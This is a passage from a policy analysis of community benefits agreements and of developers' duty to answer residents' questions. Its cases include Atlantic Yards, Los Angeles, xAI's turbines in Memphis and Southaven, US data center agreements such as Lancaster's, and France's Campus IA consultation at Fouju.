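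Eight organizations signed the agreement in June 2005, with Mayor Michael Bloomberg as a witness. More than 50 groups opposed the project. According to press reports that Been cites, only two of the eight signers had been incorporated before the negotiations. One of the others, Brooklyn United for Innovative Local Development, or BUILD, was incorporated days before it announced its support. Shortly after the signing, the developer gave BUILD $100,000, an office, furniture and computers. It later gave BUILD more money and funded other signers.

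These payments don't prove that anyone sold their support. A group that runs job training needs money, and some of its members may have wanted the jobs. But BUILD was supposed to hold the developer to its promises while depending on the developer for its rent, and residents could not vote BUILD out.

The wording was also weak. The developer agreed to "work towards" a high school, and elsewhere used the phrases "seek to" and "good faith efforts." It promised space for a health center at a rent "to be agreed upon." It could also avoid running a pre-apprenticeship program by paying the coalition $500,000. The affordable housing relied on public subsidies, and the city's housing department did not say whether it would provide them.

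A decade after the signing, the agreement had a poor reputation. Atlantic Yards Report (2015), a blog that has followed the project critically, quotes a Next City writer who called the agreement a "borderline calamity." That is critics' opinion and not the result of an audit, but the weaknesses in who signed and in the wording can be seen in the document itself, regardless of what the developer eventually built.

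### The dispute over private bargains

Been concluded from cases like this that local governments should keep CBAs out of land use decisions unless rules ensure that the negotiations are open, the negotiators are representative, and the terms are legal and enforceable.

Her broader objection is about planning. New York's usual review requires two public hearings with legal notice, and the officials who decide are elected or answer to people who are. A CBA can be settled in private before the hearings. If the neighborhood then appears satisfied, officials may approve a project they would otherwise have changed. The benefits also go wherever developers want to build, which may not be where the city needs them most. If a CBA relies on public housing money, as in Brooklyn, a private deal could shape how the city spends its budget.

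Defenders reply that the normal process often fails the people nearby. New York's community boards can only advise, and elected officials may depend on developers for campaign money. Saha and colleagues cite work by the planning scholar Laura Wolf-Powers, among others, suggesting that local governments tend to favor developers. But Wolf-Powers cautioned in 2010 that there was little evidence of what CBAs achieve.

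Evidence from Los Angeles supports the defenders. Before the 2001 agreement, a review for the city council had called enforcement of the living wage law "remarkably passive." A later audit found that the redevelopment agency often failed to check whether subsidized homes were going to the people they were meant for. A CBA that delivers only what the law already requires can still be useful if nobody was enforcing the law.

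De Barbieri (2016), in *Do Community Benefits Agreements Benefit Communities?*, argues that critics of community benefits agreements (CBAs) give the government too large a role. He sees a CBA as a private contract that settles disputes early, draws more people into public decisions and protects taxpayers. Once officials join the negotiations, developers gain constitutional protections that limit what the community can ask for. His example is a successful negotiation over an ice sports center in the Bronx.

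This is a good argument for keeping officials out of the negotiations, but it assumes that the coalition is inclusive and representative, which people disputed in Brooklyn. Private law has no test for whether a coalition represents its neighborhood. One successful negotiation doesn't show that others will succeed, or that the promised benefits will follow.

The two sides are closer on enforcement. Gross and colleagues want a CBA that community groups can enforce on their own, and they also advise writing it into the city's contract with the developer. Been recommends the same combination for any CBA that officials take into account. Los Angeles had both, but they didn't protect the housing promise because the city and the developers could revise their contract over the coalition's objections. A better rule would let the city and the developers change a shared term only with the coalition's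 written consent, or after a public session where the developer has to justify the change.

Been's other main safeguard is disclosure, which is inexpensive. A developer that applies for a permit would have to publish the terms of every agreement with a community group before the final hearing. It should also have to list its payments to those groups. Some payments are reasonable, and the Los Angeles coalition accepted money for an affiliated land trust when it settled its complaint. Residents can judge a payment better if they know about it before the vote.

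### From a vague pledge to an enforceable term

Suppose a resident at a hearing asks about noise and the company replies, "We will make every effort to keep the plant quiet at night." The chair or the resident can then ask how loud it will be, at which house, from what date, who will measure it, and what happens if the company is wrong. The answers supply most of the terms of an enforceable clause.

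> From the first day of operation, noise from the Plant will not exceed 40 decibels, averaged over any hour between 10 p.m. and 7 a.m. and measured outside any home within one mile. The Company will measure noise continuously at three homes chosen by the Coalition and will publish the readings by the tenth day of each month. An engineer chosen by the Coalition and paid by the Company will check the equipment and readings twice a year, without notice. The Company will pay $5,000 for each night above the limit and $1,000 for each day a report is late, into a fund for soundproofing nearby homes. These sums will rise each year with consumer prices. After 30 nights above the limit in any 12 months, the Company will stop running the Plant at night until the engineer confirms that the Company has fixed the problem. The Town or any member of the Coalition may enforce this clause in court. It binds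 anyone who later buys or leases the site, and only the Town and the Coalition together may agree to change it.

The number prevents an argument about what "quiet" means. The Los Angeles coalition lost a similar argument over the phrase "cause to be developed." The method of measurement matters as much as the number, because a yearly average could meet the limit despite 30 very loud nights. The date prevents the company from promising compliance at some later stage of the project.

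The company itself owes the report, so the duty can't get lost by being assigned to an organization that never signed the contract. The company is charged for each day a report is late because AEG went more than a decade without filing one and paid no penalty that Marantz mentions. The coalition chooses the engineer, and the company pays the engineer. This is better than having the coalition's volunteers do the monitoring or paying the coalition itself, which would create the problem that BUILD had. The company should deposit several years of the engineer's fees in advance so that it can't use late payment as pressure. *Community Benefits Agreements* (2026), a report about Seattle's Chinatown-International District, also advises coalitions to build financing into the contract.

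The payment for breaking a promise has to exceed the cost of keeping it, or the company can save money by breaking it. If quieter fans would cost $2 million, a company that broke the limit every night would pay that much in charges in about 13 months. A single $50,000 payment would be far less than the cost of the fans. But a coalition can't set the payment as high as it likes, because American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract payment that serves only as punishment. The parties should record how they estimated the harm, for example from the cost of soundproofing and the effect of lost sleep. A regulator writing the same term into a permit can usually rely on penalties already set by law, which is one reason to put the limit in both the contract and the permit.

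The last sentence of the clause covers sales and amendments because both undermined the housing promise in Los Angeles. A developer will resist some of these terms. If a coalition has to choose, it should give up a stricter decibel limit before the reporting or the right to sue, because a limit that nobody can check or enforce is no better than the original pledge.

Some promises are harder to make enforceable. A company can control its cooling fans, but it cannot guarantee that enough qualified local people will apply for jobs. For hiring, the contract can require steps the company does control, such as advertising every job locally two weeks before anywhere else and publishing the share of local hires. It can also set a target for that share and give the company a further duty if it falls short. The Los Angeles agreement had a similar rule for wages. If fewer than 56% of jobs paid a living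 wage for two years running, and AEG had also broken certain other terms, it had to meet the coalition and look for further steps. Without yearly reports, nobody could tell whether this duty had been triggered.

### When a private deal silences questions

A private negotiation can replace public questioning when the subject mainly concerns the people who sign and both sides already know the relevant facts. Good examples are how to spend a parks fund and a wage standard that a city could not legally require in a permit. Residents may get more from a small team negotiating with a lawyer's help than from a dozen people speaking for three minutes each at a public hearing.

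An agreement between a company and a local coalition can't replace public questions about risks. Whether the company has studied flooding matters to people downstream who have never heard of the coalition. The coalition also needs those answers, since it can't negotiate a sensible noise limit until it knows how loud the machines are.

A right to private answers may also achieve little once the coalition has given up its leverage. In Los Angeles, AEG had to tell the coalition about prospective tenants and arrange meetings between the two before signing leases. Coalition representatives confirmed that it did, but AEG's executive for external affairs told Marantz that this had not affected which tenants it chose.

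The greater danger is that a CBA can remove the best-informed critics from a public hearing. In Los Angeles, coalition members promised to testify in support of the project. Years later, some of the people Marantz interviewed could not discuss certain topics because of non-disparagement agreements or lawyers' confidentiality. Groups outside a deal can still object, as the Brooklyn opponents did, but they may lack the lawyers or documents the signers had.

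A law on public questioning can prevent most of this without banning CBAs. It can require the company to hold its question session before signing an agreement with any group, so that nobody has to give up a question to get a benefit. It can also void any term that stops a signer from asking questions, testifying truthfully, talking to regulators or reporting a breach. The law could still allow a promise not to sue over the approval, since that is usually what the developer is paying for. But the promise should cover only the project as the company described it in public, so that a company that gave false answers or later changed its plans would lose the protection.

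## Questioning the builders of data centers in the United States

American data center developers rarely face anything like Quebec's question sessions. They need approvals from several bodies, and each approval gives somebody a chance to ask questions. The table shows what usually happens, though details vary by state.

| Decision | Who decides | Must the company reply to residents? | What silence costs it |
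|---|---|---|---|
| Rezoning or special use permit | City council, county board or planning commission | Usually not | Possibly a "no" vote, a delay or stricter conditions |
| Air permit | State or local environmental agency | No; the agency responds to written comments | Nothing, if the application is complete |
| Water permit or supply | State agency; local water utility | No | Nothing, if the application is complete |
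| Electricity rates | State utility commission | The power company must answer the parties' written questions; the data center company must do so only if it joins the case | The commission can order an answer or discount the evidence |
| Grid connection | Power company or regional grid operator | No | Nothing |
| Tax relief | Council, county or state agency | Rarely | Officials can refuse, unless a law grants the relief automatically |
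| Federal review | The federal agency with a decision to make | No; the agency does the study | Usually nothing |

Companies have the most to lose when they ask for rezoning or tax relief, because officials can refuse both. But residents at those meetings usually can't compel an answer. They have a little more leverage when a project needs a special use permit, because in many states the applicant has to show that the project meets criteria in the zoning law, such as not harming neighboring property. An unanswered question about noise can then lead to a denial. Utility commissions can compel answers, but the power company is usually the one being questioned.

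A company can avoid the zoning vote by choosing a site where data centers are already legal, as xAI did in Memphis. Many local governments are closing this gap. *Before Breaking Ground* (2026), from the Federation of American Scientists, a nonprofit policy group, reviews 42 local measures on data centers, 33 of them from 2026. Several now require a special permit for each data center, so the application goes to a public hearing instead of being left to staff.

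Data center developers often get tax relief without a hearing, because many states exempt data center equipment from sales tax under a general law. Only 11 of the 36 states with subsidy programs disclose which companies benefit, according to an FAS memo, *Empowering Communities through Community Benefit Agreements in AI-Fueled Data Center Development*. In Port Washington, Wisconsin, by contrast, 66% of voters chose to require a public vote before any data center developer can get a tax incentive there.

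### The federal route narrows

The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA) requires a federal review of a data center only when a federal agency must make a decision about it, such as whether to lease it public land or let it fill a wetland. Many projects on private land need no such decision. Air permits don't trigger a review, because Congress exempted decisions under the Clean Air Act from NEPA in 1974. Where NEPA applies, the company only supplies information to the agency.

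Two changes in 2025 weakened federal review further. One was the Supreme Court's 8–0 ruling on May 29 in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, which favored an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. An appeals court had overturned the railway's approval, partly because the federal study hadn't fully examined the extra drilling and refining that the line would encourage. The Supreme Court held that an agency doesn't have to study the effects of separate projects that it doesn't regulate, and that judges must defer substantially to agencies on how far a study goes. It also said that a flawed study doesn't automatically invalidate an approval.

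An agency leasing land for a data center could therefore probably leave out the effects of a gas plant that another company builds nearby to power it. The ruling also makes dismissing a serious comment less risky for an agency, because a court is now less likely to overturn the approval. The justices had a reasonable concern, since the study in that case was more than 3,600 pages long and opponents had still won in the lower court by pointing to what it left out.

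The second change was that the White House's Council on Environmental Quality withdrew its NEPA regulations, effective April 11, 2025. Since 1978 these had required federal agencies to publish a draft of each full environmental study, ask for comments and respond to them in the final version. Agencies now follow their own procedures. Several, including the Interior Department, have moved most of theirs into guidance, which is easier to change, and made it optional to ask for comments on a draft. NEPA itself still requires an agency to ask for comments when it announces a full study, but doesn't explicitly require it to answer them.

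More data centers may end up on federal land. A July 2025 executive order directs agencies to speed up environmental reviews and make land available for projects that add more than 100 megawatts of electricity demand, according to *Key Considerations for Data Center Development* (Tyndall, Cowie-Haskell and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. States with their own environmental review laws, such as California, can still demand a fuller study. Elsewhere, residents depend mostly on local officials and state regulators.

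### What nondisclosure agreements keep out of hearings

Data center developers usually do most of their planning in private before a project reaches a public hearing. Tyndall and colleagues describe developers comparing sites, asking utilities about power and discussing incentives with economic development officials, typically under confidentiality agreements.

Developers commonly approach a county through a newly formed company whose name doesn't identify the site's operator. Before sharing any figures, they ask officials to sign a nondisclosure agreement (NDA). FAS reports that companies often use NDAs to hide energy use, water consumption and sometimes the operator's identity. By the time of the hearing, the officials who know the figures have promised not to reveal them, and the audience may not know which company to question.

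Developers have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Landowners raise their prices when they learn that a large technology company is buying, and competitors can learn about a company's plans from the amount of power it requests. The concern about land prices no longer applies once the developer controls the land. The concern about competitors is weaker after the developer has applied for a permit, because officials can't sensibly judge the project without knowing how much power and water it will need.

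Secrecy can also continue after approval. FAS found that an agreement in DeKalb, Illinois, treats building plans as confidential and requires the city to let the developer review public records requests and redact documents. In El Paso, Texas, the city may inspect the site only once a year, escorted by the developer's staff.

Legislators in several states introduced bills in 2026 to restrict NDAs, but FAS found that most of the 12 state bills and executive orders it reviewed deal with who pays for power, water and grid connections. Its summary lists separate electricity rates, mandatory reporting of water and energy use, and environmental reviews, but no limits on NDAs and no duty to answer residents. Pennsylvania comes closest to such a duty. Governor Josh Shapiro announced an executive order under which developers must provide information on subjects including energy costs and community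 engagement to qualify for certain state tax incentives. Companies that don't want the incentives can ignore the requirement.

Tyndall and colleagues suggest limiting the scope and timing of NDAs so that they protect only genuinely competitive information. A stricter rule would end any NDA with a public body when the company applies for a permit. The hearing notice would have to name the operator and give the site's peak power and water use. Some developers build before finding a tenant and couldn't name an operator, but they could still give the site's maximum power and water use, and the permit could make those figures the limit.

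### xAI in Memphis and Southaven

When xAI set up its first Memphis data center in 2024, some elected officials learned about it from the news. The local Chamber of Commerce, which managed the company's public relations, told residents that a private business had no obligation to seek their views. ProPublica found that the Chamber held at least 12 invitation-only meetings about the project and none open to the public. The Chamber also ran a 30-minute webinar called "xAI: Asked & Answered" the same week as the county health department's hearing on 15 permanent gas turbines.

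xAI's executive, Brent Mayo, left that hearing, on April 25, 2025, before the public comments, but he may have had little chance to speak. According to the Tri-State Defender, the crowd drowned him out before he had finished introducing himself. If so, the company has a fair complaint, because nobody can answer questions over constant jeering. It also had information that might have helped its case. It planned to cut the turbines' nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, to 2 parts per million, against a federal limit of 25. An independent chair who put the questions one at a time would have been useful to both sides.

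Fortune (2025) reported that the health department had received 1,700 public comments by June. The department granted the permit in July. The Southern Environmental Law Center appealed on behalf of the NAACP and a local group, and the county's air pollution board dismissed the appeal 6–1 in December, according to the Memphis Flyer.

Across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, xAI started running turbines on trailers in August 2025 and eventually had 27. The state regulator had told the company it didn't need a permit as long as the turbines were mobile and ran for less than 12 months. With no permit application, there was no permit hearing, and nobody was officially tracking the emissions. People living less than half a mile away could hear a constant hum.

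xAI then applied to install 41 permanent turbines, and nobody from the company spoke at the residents' hearing in February 2026. Eight days later, Cohen (2026), who represents Memphis in Congress, wrote to Mayo. He asked the company to publish its emissions data and permit status and to promise notice of any further power plants, but a member of Congress writing alone can't compel a reply.

The state permit board voted on March 10 in Jackson, a three-hour drive from Southaven, on the day of a primary election. The regulator had given five days' notice of the meeting and responded to public comments only the Saturday before, according to a letter from the NAACP that Rozier describes. Mayo spoke this time, thanking the regulator for helping xAI "lead the global AI race" and telling the board that all the turbines had advanced emission controls. He then declined to answer reporters' questions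 and gave them only his account on X, Elon Musk's social network. Shannon Samsa, a local organizer, said none of the concerned residents had been able to reach him or anyone else at the company.

All six board members present voted for the permit. They had technical grounds, because modeling by the state and the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that the area would still meet national air standards. But xAI had spoken to the board, which could refuse the permit, and not at the hearing where residents spoke. This made sense for the company, since it lost nothing by staying silent in Southaven. Barring the board from voting until xAI had answered the February questions in writing would have been an easy way to change that.

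The Southern Environmental Law Center (2026) appealed on April 9. It argued that the regulator should have required offsets (emission cuts at other polluters nearby) because the Memphis area already fails federal smog standards. Our Tupelo (2026) reported that on July 30 the regulator let 13 of the temporary turbines run past the original 12-month deadline, three of them for up to five more months.

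The NAACP had sued xAI in federal court in April for running the 27 temporary turbines without a permit. Earthjustice, which helps represent the NAACP, says in *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities* that the plant could emit more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. In May the NAACP asked the judge to shut the turbines down while the case continued, the Mississippi Free Press reported. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side in June, according to Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026). The department cited national security and the military's use of Grok, xAI's AI model.

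The court rejected the Justice Department's attempt to end the case in October, and xAI's on October 30. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes Judge Debra Brown as finding that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air rules, that the plaintiffs have the right to sue under the Clean Air Act, and that such private suits don't usurp the president's power to enforce the law. The ruling doesn't decide whether xAI broke the law. Southaven residents have also proposed a class action over the noise, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises*.

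If the NAACP's case goes ahead, its lawyers can send xAI written questions, called interrogatories. xAI would have a much stronger duty to answer these than it had to answer residents at the hearings. The public might still not see all the answers, since judges often let companies keep business information confidential during a lawsuit.

### What ten local governments obtained

A local government can also write a company's promises into a contract. FAS spent the summer of 2026 looking for such contracts with data center developers by searching news reports and filing public records requests, as it explains in *How We Found Eight Data Center Community Benefit Agreements*. Most of the eight it found were public records, but FAS could get some only by request, and only the one from Lancaster, Pennsylvania, was posted publicly.

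FAS's later review, *Before Breaking Ground*, covers ten agreements. FAS calls them all community benefits agreements, but local governments negotiated them, so they are mostly public agreements. They are also less settled than "executed" suggests, since some of the St. Louis terms may still be under negotiation, and for Warrenton, Missouri, FAS relied on a cost-benefit analysis of the agreement.

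The agreements are mainly about money. Nine of the ten deal with taxes and eight with payments to the community, but only six cover water, six cover energy and five cover noise. In Cedar Rapids, Iowa, the developer will pay $18 million into a community fund, about 3% of the estimated $529 million in property tax that the city will give back over 20 years. The deal isn't necessarily bad, because the city could still keep more than $400 million in tax and the developer might have gone elsewhere without a rebate. But residents can judge it only if they see both the payment and the rebate.

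Frederick County, Maryland, negotiated more than $110 million for schools, parks and other projects, in an agreement with no tax break. In return, it froze its zoning rules for the project, and any later county restriction on the site is automatically a breach of contract. The agreement also limits noise at the property line to 55 decibels, instead of the 70 the zoning would have allowed, and requires a public hearing before it can be amended.

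FAS's totals can mislead because they count the topics each agreement mentions, regardless of what the agreement says about them. Transparency appears in nine of the ten agreements, but one of these is the DeKalb agreement, which keeps building plans confidential. FAS also concludes that none of the agreements has binding job requirements, which seems too harsh. FAS itself reports that the Warrenton developer must create at least 35 jobs in each of two phases or make extra payments, and that El Paso can cut a developer's tax relief if it misses its target of 50 jobs.

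Lancaster's agreement, signed in late 2025, is the most detailed on community benefits. It covers three data centers on two 75-acre campuses and lasts 20 years. The table draws on FAS's review and on Columbia Law School's *Community Benefits Agreements and Data Center Development* (2026).

| Term | What the developers promised | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Each campus stays within the background noise level at certain neighboring properties | No decibel figure; the city can complain only once every two years |
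| Electricity | All from clean sources, backed by a $10 million letter of credit | Buying renewable energy credits counts |
| Water | No more than 20,000 gallons of city water a day per campus, with closed-loop cooling | The agreement doesn't say where the water will come from |
| Air | Emission controls on backup generators; copies of permits for the city | No required reduction and no air monitoring |
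| Money | $20.25 million for a community foundation and a city clean energy fund | No direct community representative on the committee that spends the foundation's share |
| Jobs | A local hiring plan with percentage goals | Only "good faith efforts" to meet them |
| Electronic waste | A disposal plan | The parties still have to agree on it |
| Information | A website that answers residents' questions; a yearly energy report at a public council meeting | Answers only have to be "timely" |

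The water limit is the strongest term because it sets an amount that can be checked with a meter. A large data center can use up to 5 million gallons of water a day, according to FAS.

The noise term is weaker than it looks because, as Columbia Law School points out, each campus could meet the limit while the two together exceed it. At a house where each campus is exactly as loud as the existing background, the three equal sources of sound would together be almost 5 decibels louder than the background alone.

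The two analyses also differ on the clean energy penalty. FAS describes it as up to $10 million per building. In Columbia's reading, any payment comes out of a single $10 million letter of credit, which shrinks by $2.5 million for each data center that opens in compliance, and the developers face no further liability. In either case, developers can probably avoid paying by buying credits, which don't require them to use clean power directly.

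Of the ten agreements, the one with the website comes closest to imposing a duty to answer. Residents can post questions there and the developers must reply, but there is no deadline, and nobody decides whether a reply is adequate. A city copying this clause could require written answers within a set time, such as 14 days, and a public log of unanswered questions. It could also let the council call the developer in when answers are late or evasive.

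Lancaster can ask a court to enforce the agreement after giving the developers notice and time to fix a breach. Residents would have to persuade the city to act, and Columbia warns that small cities may not have the money or staff to take on such large companies.

The city also negotiated late. According to FAS, the agreement lacks hiring targets and air monitoring because the city had lost leverage by the time zoning opinions were out and demolition had begun. This is plausible, though the city might have given up those terms anyway in exchange for the water limit or the money. Lancaster Stands Up, a community group, says it received the text only two days before the council voted, which left residents almost no time to ask about it.

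### Which pledges a community can enforce

Technology companies made public promises to host communities in 2026. In January, Microsoft said that it would pay enough for electricity to keep its data centers from raising other customers' bills, replenish more water than it uses, and not ask local governments to cut its property taxes. In March, the White House coordinated a Ratepayer Protection Pledge under which developers would pay their share of power costs. By July, the pledge had more than 200 signatories, including developers, utilities and states.

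The Ratepayer Protection Pledge isn't binding, and neither is a company's announcement of its own plans. Regulators can sometimes punish a company for misleading the public, but a resident whose electricity bill rises can't sue to make a signatory pay. Still, a company that breaks a pledge may find the next town harder to persuade.

State utility commissions can make much the same promise binding. Tyndall and colleagues found that by mid-2026 commissions had approved 42 special rates, known as tariffs, to protect other customers from the costs of data centers and other very large users. A tariff sets the terms on which the data center gets its electricity, so the company can't later choose not to follow it. Whether it protects households depends on how the commission divides the costs.

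Contracts also differ in how firmly they bind developers. Pima County, Arizona, can't ask a court to order its developer to keep its promises, and disputes over renewable energy go to nonbinding mediation. In St. Louis, the developer has to make "reasonable efforts" to get half its energy from renewable sources within five years. If it fails, it only has to "endeavor" to buy credits. Both contracts are legally binding, but on clean energy they give the community little more than a pledge would.

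A local government can start by asking a company to put its pledge in the contract. A company that has announced it won't seek property tax cuts should have no difficulty agreeing to that in writing, as the St. Louis developer did. If it refuses, a council member can ask why at the public hearing, before the vote.

### Moratoria and the case against local hearings

Many communities have paused negotiations. Tyndall and colleagues counted 54 local moratoria by July 2026, almost all temporary. They usually last from a few months to about a year, to give officials time to write rules. That month, New York Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the first statewide moratorium, for one year. Maine's legislature had also passed a moratorium, but the governor vetoed it.

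In June 2026, 86% of voters in Monterey Park, California, supported a permanent ban on data centers in the city. Courts can stop local efforts to restrict data centers. Residents of Frederick County wanted a referendum on a 2,614-acre data center zone, but Maryland's Supreme Court blocked it, partly because zoning decisions there aren't open to referendum. Hill County, Texas, lifted its moratorium after a developer sued.

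Supporters of faster construction argue that local hearings let a few people block projects of national value. AI-related investment accounted for an estimated 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025, according to a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis analysis that Tyndall and colleagues cite. Politicians of both parties consider AI important to national security. The benefits of a data center are spread across the country, while its noise and demand for water are concentrated near the site, so a town may reasonably refuse a project that would benefit the country. If thousands of towns did so, the country could have too few data centers.

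Data Center Watch, a group that tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion worth of projects that opponents blocked or delayed between May 2024 and March 2025, as FAS reports. This is the most widely cited figure for the damage. More disruptions followed in the second quarter of 2025 than in the previous two years combined. For comparison, FAS puts investment in data centers in 2025 at $400 billion.

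The $64 billion figure is a poor measure of what hearings cost the country. It combines canceled projects with delayed ones, and a developer who loses one site may build at another. A project can also have power or financing problems as well as local opposition. The count ends before the 2026 wave of moratoria, so the current total is probably much higher. It's reasonable to think that opposition is slowing construction substantially, but nobody has measured how much of that is due to hearings.

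Critics of the industry reply that secrecy provokes much of the opposition. In FAS's interviews with officials and advocates, water utilities and environmental advocates were most consistently frustrated that they had no standard reports for checking a data center's water and energy use against the developer's promises. People who learn about a project late, from a company they can't identify, have good reason to be suspicious.

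This explanation is plausible but incomplete. FAS also heard that complaints used to be about specific problems such as noise, but have recently broadened into opposition to data centers in general. One local official said they now spend most of their time "trying to establish a common understanding of facts." In polls that Tyndall and colleagues cite, the share of people who would strongly oppose a data center nearby rose from 24% to 55% between August 2025 and May 2026. Answers about one site's water use probably won't persuade people who object to AI itself. No one has compared towns where developers answered questions early with similar towns where they didn't.

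A duty to answer also doesn't give a town a veto. A state that thinks local councils refuse too many data centers could decide on permits itself, as West Virginia has begun to do, and still require each developer to answer residents before the decision. Quebec does roughly this for large projects. A town that already has a moratorium would make good use of the pause by writing such a duty into its new zoning rules, because developers will have to follow them to build there.

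## A worked example: the Campus IA data center in France

In France, the developer of one of Europe's largest planned AI data centers has had to reply in public to the people living around it. The project, Campus IA (IA is French for AI), would put about a dozen data centers on 70 hectares of farmland at Fouju, a village of about 650 people southeast of Paris. The company's owners are MGX, a technology fund from Abu Dhabi; Bpifrance, the French state's investment bank; Mistral AI, a French developer of AI models; and the chipmaker Nvidia.

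The company puts the cost at €30 billion to €50 billion. A first phase of about €8 billion, due in 2028, covers three data centers and a training center. Nine more data centers would follow from 2029. The full site would need 1,400 megawatts of power, a little less than the output of the new nuclear reactor at Flamanville in Normandy.

### How the procedure worked

Campus IA volunteered for the consultation. The list of large projects that developers must refer to the CNDP, France's public debate commission, did not include data centers, according to the commission's guarantors in the consultation file (Campus IA, 2025). The environmental code doesn't count data centers as industrial equipment because it doesn't consider them an industrial activity.

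A developer can still ask for guarantors under article L. 121-17 of the code. Campus IA and RTE, which runs France's high-voltage grid, did so on July 10, 2025. CNDP's *Décision n° 2025/119/CAMPUS IA/1* (2025) appointed Nathalie Durand and François Gillard on July 23.

Once the company volunteered, it had to follow the rest of the procedure. The guarantors observe the consultation and publish a report, the developer has two months to publish a reply, and the guarantors then publish their opinion of that reply. In a voluntary consultation the developer chooses the format, so the guarantors could only advise on it. They interviewed about 60 people beforehand and asked for two extra sessions, one on the national need for data centers and one on jobs. The company agreed to both.

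The dates of the later steps come from *Calendrier du projet Campus IA*, a timeline by Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, the group of local councils that owned the land.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 19, 2025 | Announcement of the project at an investment summit in Versailles |
| October 13 to November 23, 2025 | Consultation |
| December 22, 2025 | Guarantors' report |
| January 26, 2026 | Campus IA and RTE announce a grid connection contract |
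| Late February 2026 | Deadline for the company's reply |
| April 24, 2026 | Guarantors' opinion on the reply |
| April 30 to May 30, 2026 | Public inquiry |
| July 29, 2026 | Environmental permits |
| August 28, 2026 | Building permit for the first phase |
| September 2026 | Start of construction |

### Who came and what they asked

The opening meeting in Fouju drew 135 people and the closing meeting drew 85. Between them, a webinar drew 68, an environmental workshop 21 and a jobs workshop 68. *Bilan de la concertation* (Durand and Gillard, 2025) puts total attendance at about 550. These five events total 377, and the larger figure seems to include people at a Beaujolais nouveau evening in the village. Nobody kept a sign-in sheet, so anyone who went to two meetings probably counts twice. People also posted 137 contributions online, and local groups and councils wrote 18 position papers.

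Many of the questions were about the project's purpose, such as whether France needed so much computing power and how a venture with large foreign shareholders would make the country digitally independent. Participants also asked about electricity, water, noise from the cooling systems and backup generators, the loss of farmland, and whether the buildings could heat local homes and offices. Several objected to calling the site a campus, since it would consist almost entirely of data centers.

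The company attended and answered questions, which xAI did not do at the Southaven hearing. Durand and Gillard found that its representatives generally answered every question asked aloud, in as much detail as the stage of the project allowed. The guarantors had advised them to answer each question as it came, which makes it harder to skip an awkward one.

Some participants complained about how long the company talked. At the opening meeting, the company and its partners spoke for about half the time and the public for 28%, while moderators and elected officials took most of the rest. Answers usually take longer than questions, so this split isn't evidence of bad faith, but the company's half also included its presentation. A time limit on presentations, like the BAPE's 20-minute limit in Quebec, would have left more time for questions.

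The timetable was also tight. The consultation ran through a school holiday, and the company held the jobs workshop and the closing meeting on the same day. The consultation was on whether to build, but one participant objected that the company was already describing the project as though it would go ahead: "You put everything in the future tense."

### From question to answer

**Water.** Participants asked whether the company had ruled out open-circuit cooling, and whether air cooling could cope with the heat from AI training. The company said the first three data centers will use dry cooling, which needs no water. It gave no firm answer for the other nine, which could use gray water (lightly used wastewater) in a closed or open circuit.

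The regional plan favors putting data centers on land that is already built up. Participants asked why the company had chosen fields over sites such as a former power station nearby, where the electricity company EDF was inviting proposals. The company replied that it had examined 55 possible sites across France and needed a large plot with a fast grid connection. It didn't present any of the other sites, so nobody could check whether a disused industrial site would have met the same criteria. Publishing the list with a reason for each rejection, perhaps without the names of private landowners, would have made that check possible.

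**Height.** The neighboring village of Crisenoy had already persuaded the state to limit a planned prison's buildings next door to about 15 meters. It asked Campus IA to redesign its data centers, which would be up to 20 meters tall. After the public inquiry, the member of parliament Arnaud Bonnet still described the project as 20 meters high, according to the Assemblée nationale's *Implantation d'un datacenter en Seine-et-Marne*, so Crisenoy's request seems to have failed. The guarantors asked for images showing the buildings next to the village, and in April 2026 they were still asking for details about the landscape.

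Questions about jobs remained open. The CNDP's (2025) letter setting out the guarantors' task cited an estimate of 500 direct jobs and more than 1,000 indirect ones, but the company's consultation file promised only "several hundred" direct jobs. In a written submission, LaFibre.info (2025), an online forum about telecoms networks, asked the company to clarify the difference. The guarantors listed the need for workers among the points the company should explain. Four months later, they wrote that it still had to give details on training and local employment.

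Participants also called for a national moratorium on data centers and a national debate, neither of which a company could grant. The guarantors passed these requests on to the state, but the two-month deadline applied only to the developers.

### What the guarantors could not do

In CNDP's *Avis sur la réponse de Campus IA au bilan des garant.e.s* (2026), Durand and Gillard judged the company's replies "sufficiently complete at this stage." The company had decided to continue with the project and had promised better communication and sessions for young people. But it would release its studies of health, water, noise, landscape and soil only when the public inquiry opened, although the guarantors had asked in December for each study to go online as soon as it was ready.

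The inquiry opened six days after the guarantors' letter, which left them almost no time to press their requests. Residents then had a month to read and comment on the studies. A company can reasonably hold back a half-finished noise model that might mislead people. That reason doesn't apply to the wildlife survey, which the guarantors were still asking for even though the company had been using its findings since before the consultation opened. The survey had found a protected bird, the corn bunting, and the company had taken its consultation file offline for 36 hours to redraw the project's boundary.

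The guarantors also wanted a public meeting before the inquiry to explain what the company had learned. The company had presented the results in a webinar on March 30, but the guarantors apparently did not consider that enough. They also asked for a monitoring committee with residents, environmental groups and independent scientists, in addition to the steering committee led by a state official.

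All of these were requests. The guarantors could criticize the reply, but they couldn't order the company to publish a study, and they couldn't postpone the inquiry or recommend against the project. Under a stricter rule, the inquiry couldn't open until the guarantors confirmed that every study they listed had been online for, say, 45 days. A company that wanted to start building soon would then have a good reason to publish early.

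### Permits and lawsuits

A French public inquiry comes late, after the company has applied for its permits. At Fouju, three commissioners ran a single inquiry for the environmental permits, the building permit and a change to the local zoning plan. They held five sessions where people could meet them, and also took comments online.

Opponents handed out a leaflet, *Pour des territoires vivants, refusons "Campus IA" !* (2026), which criticized the developers for dividing the project into three phases. Terra Daily's *France's data centre ambitions bump up against rural fears* reported that the regional environmental authority had called the project's scale "extraordinary." Bonnet told the government that the inquiry had been "botched" in a month, which is very short for a project of this size, especially when most of the studies had only just come out.

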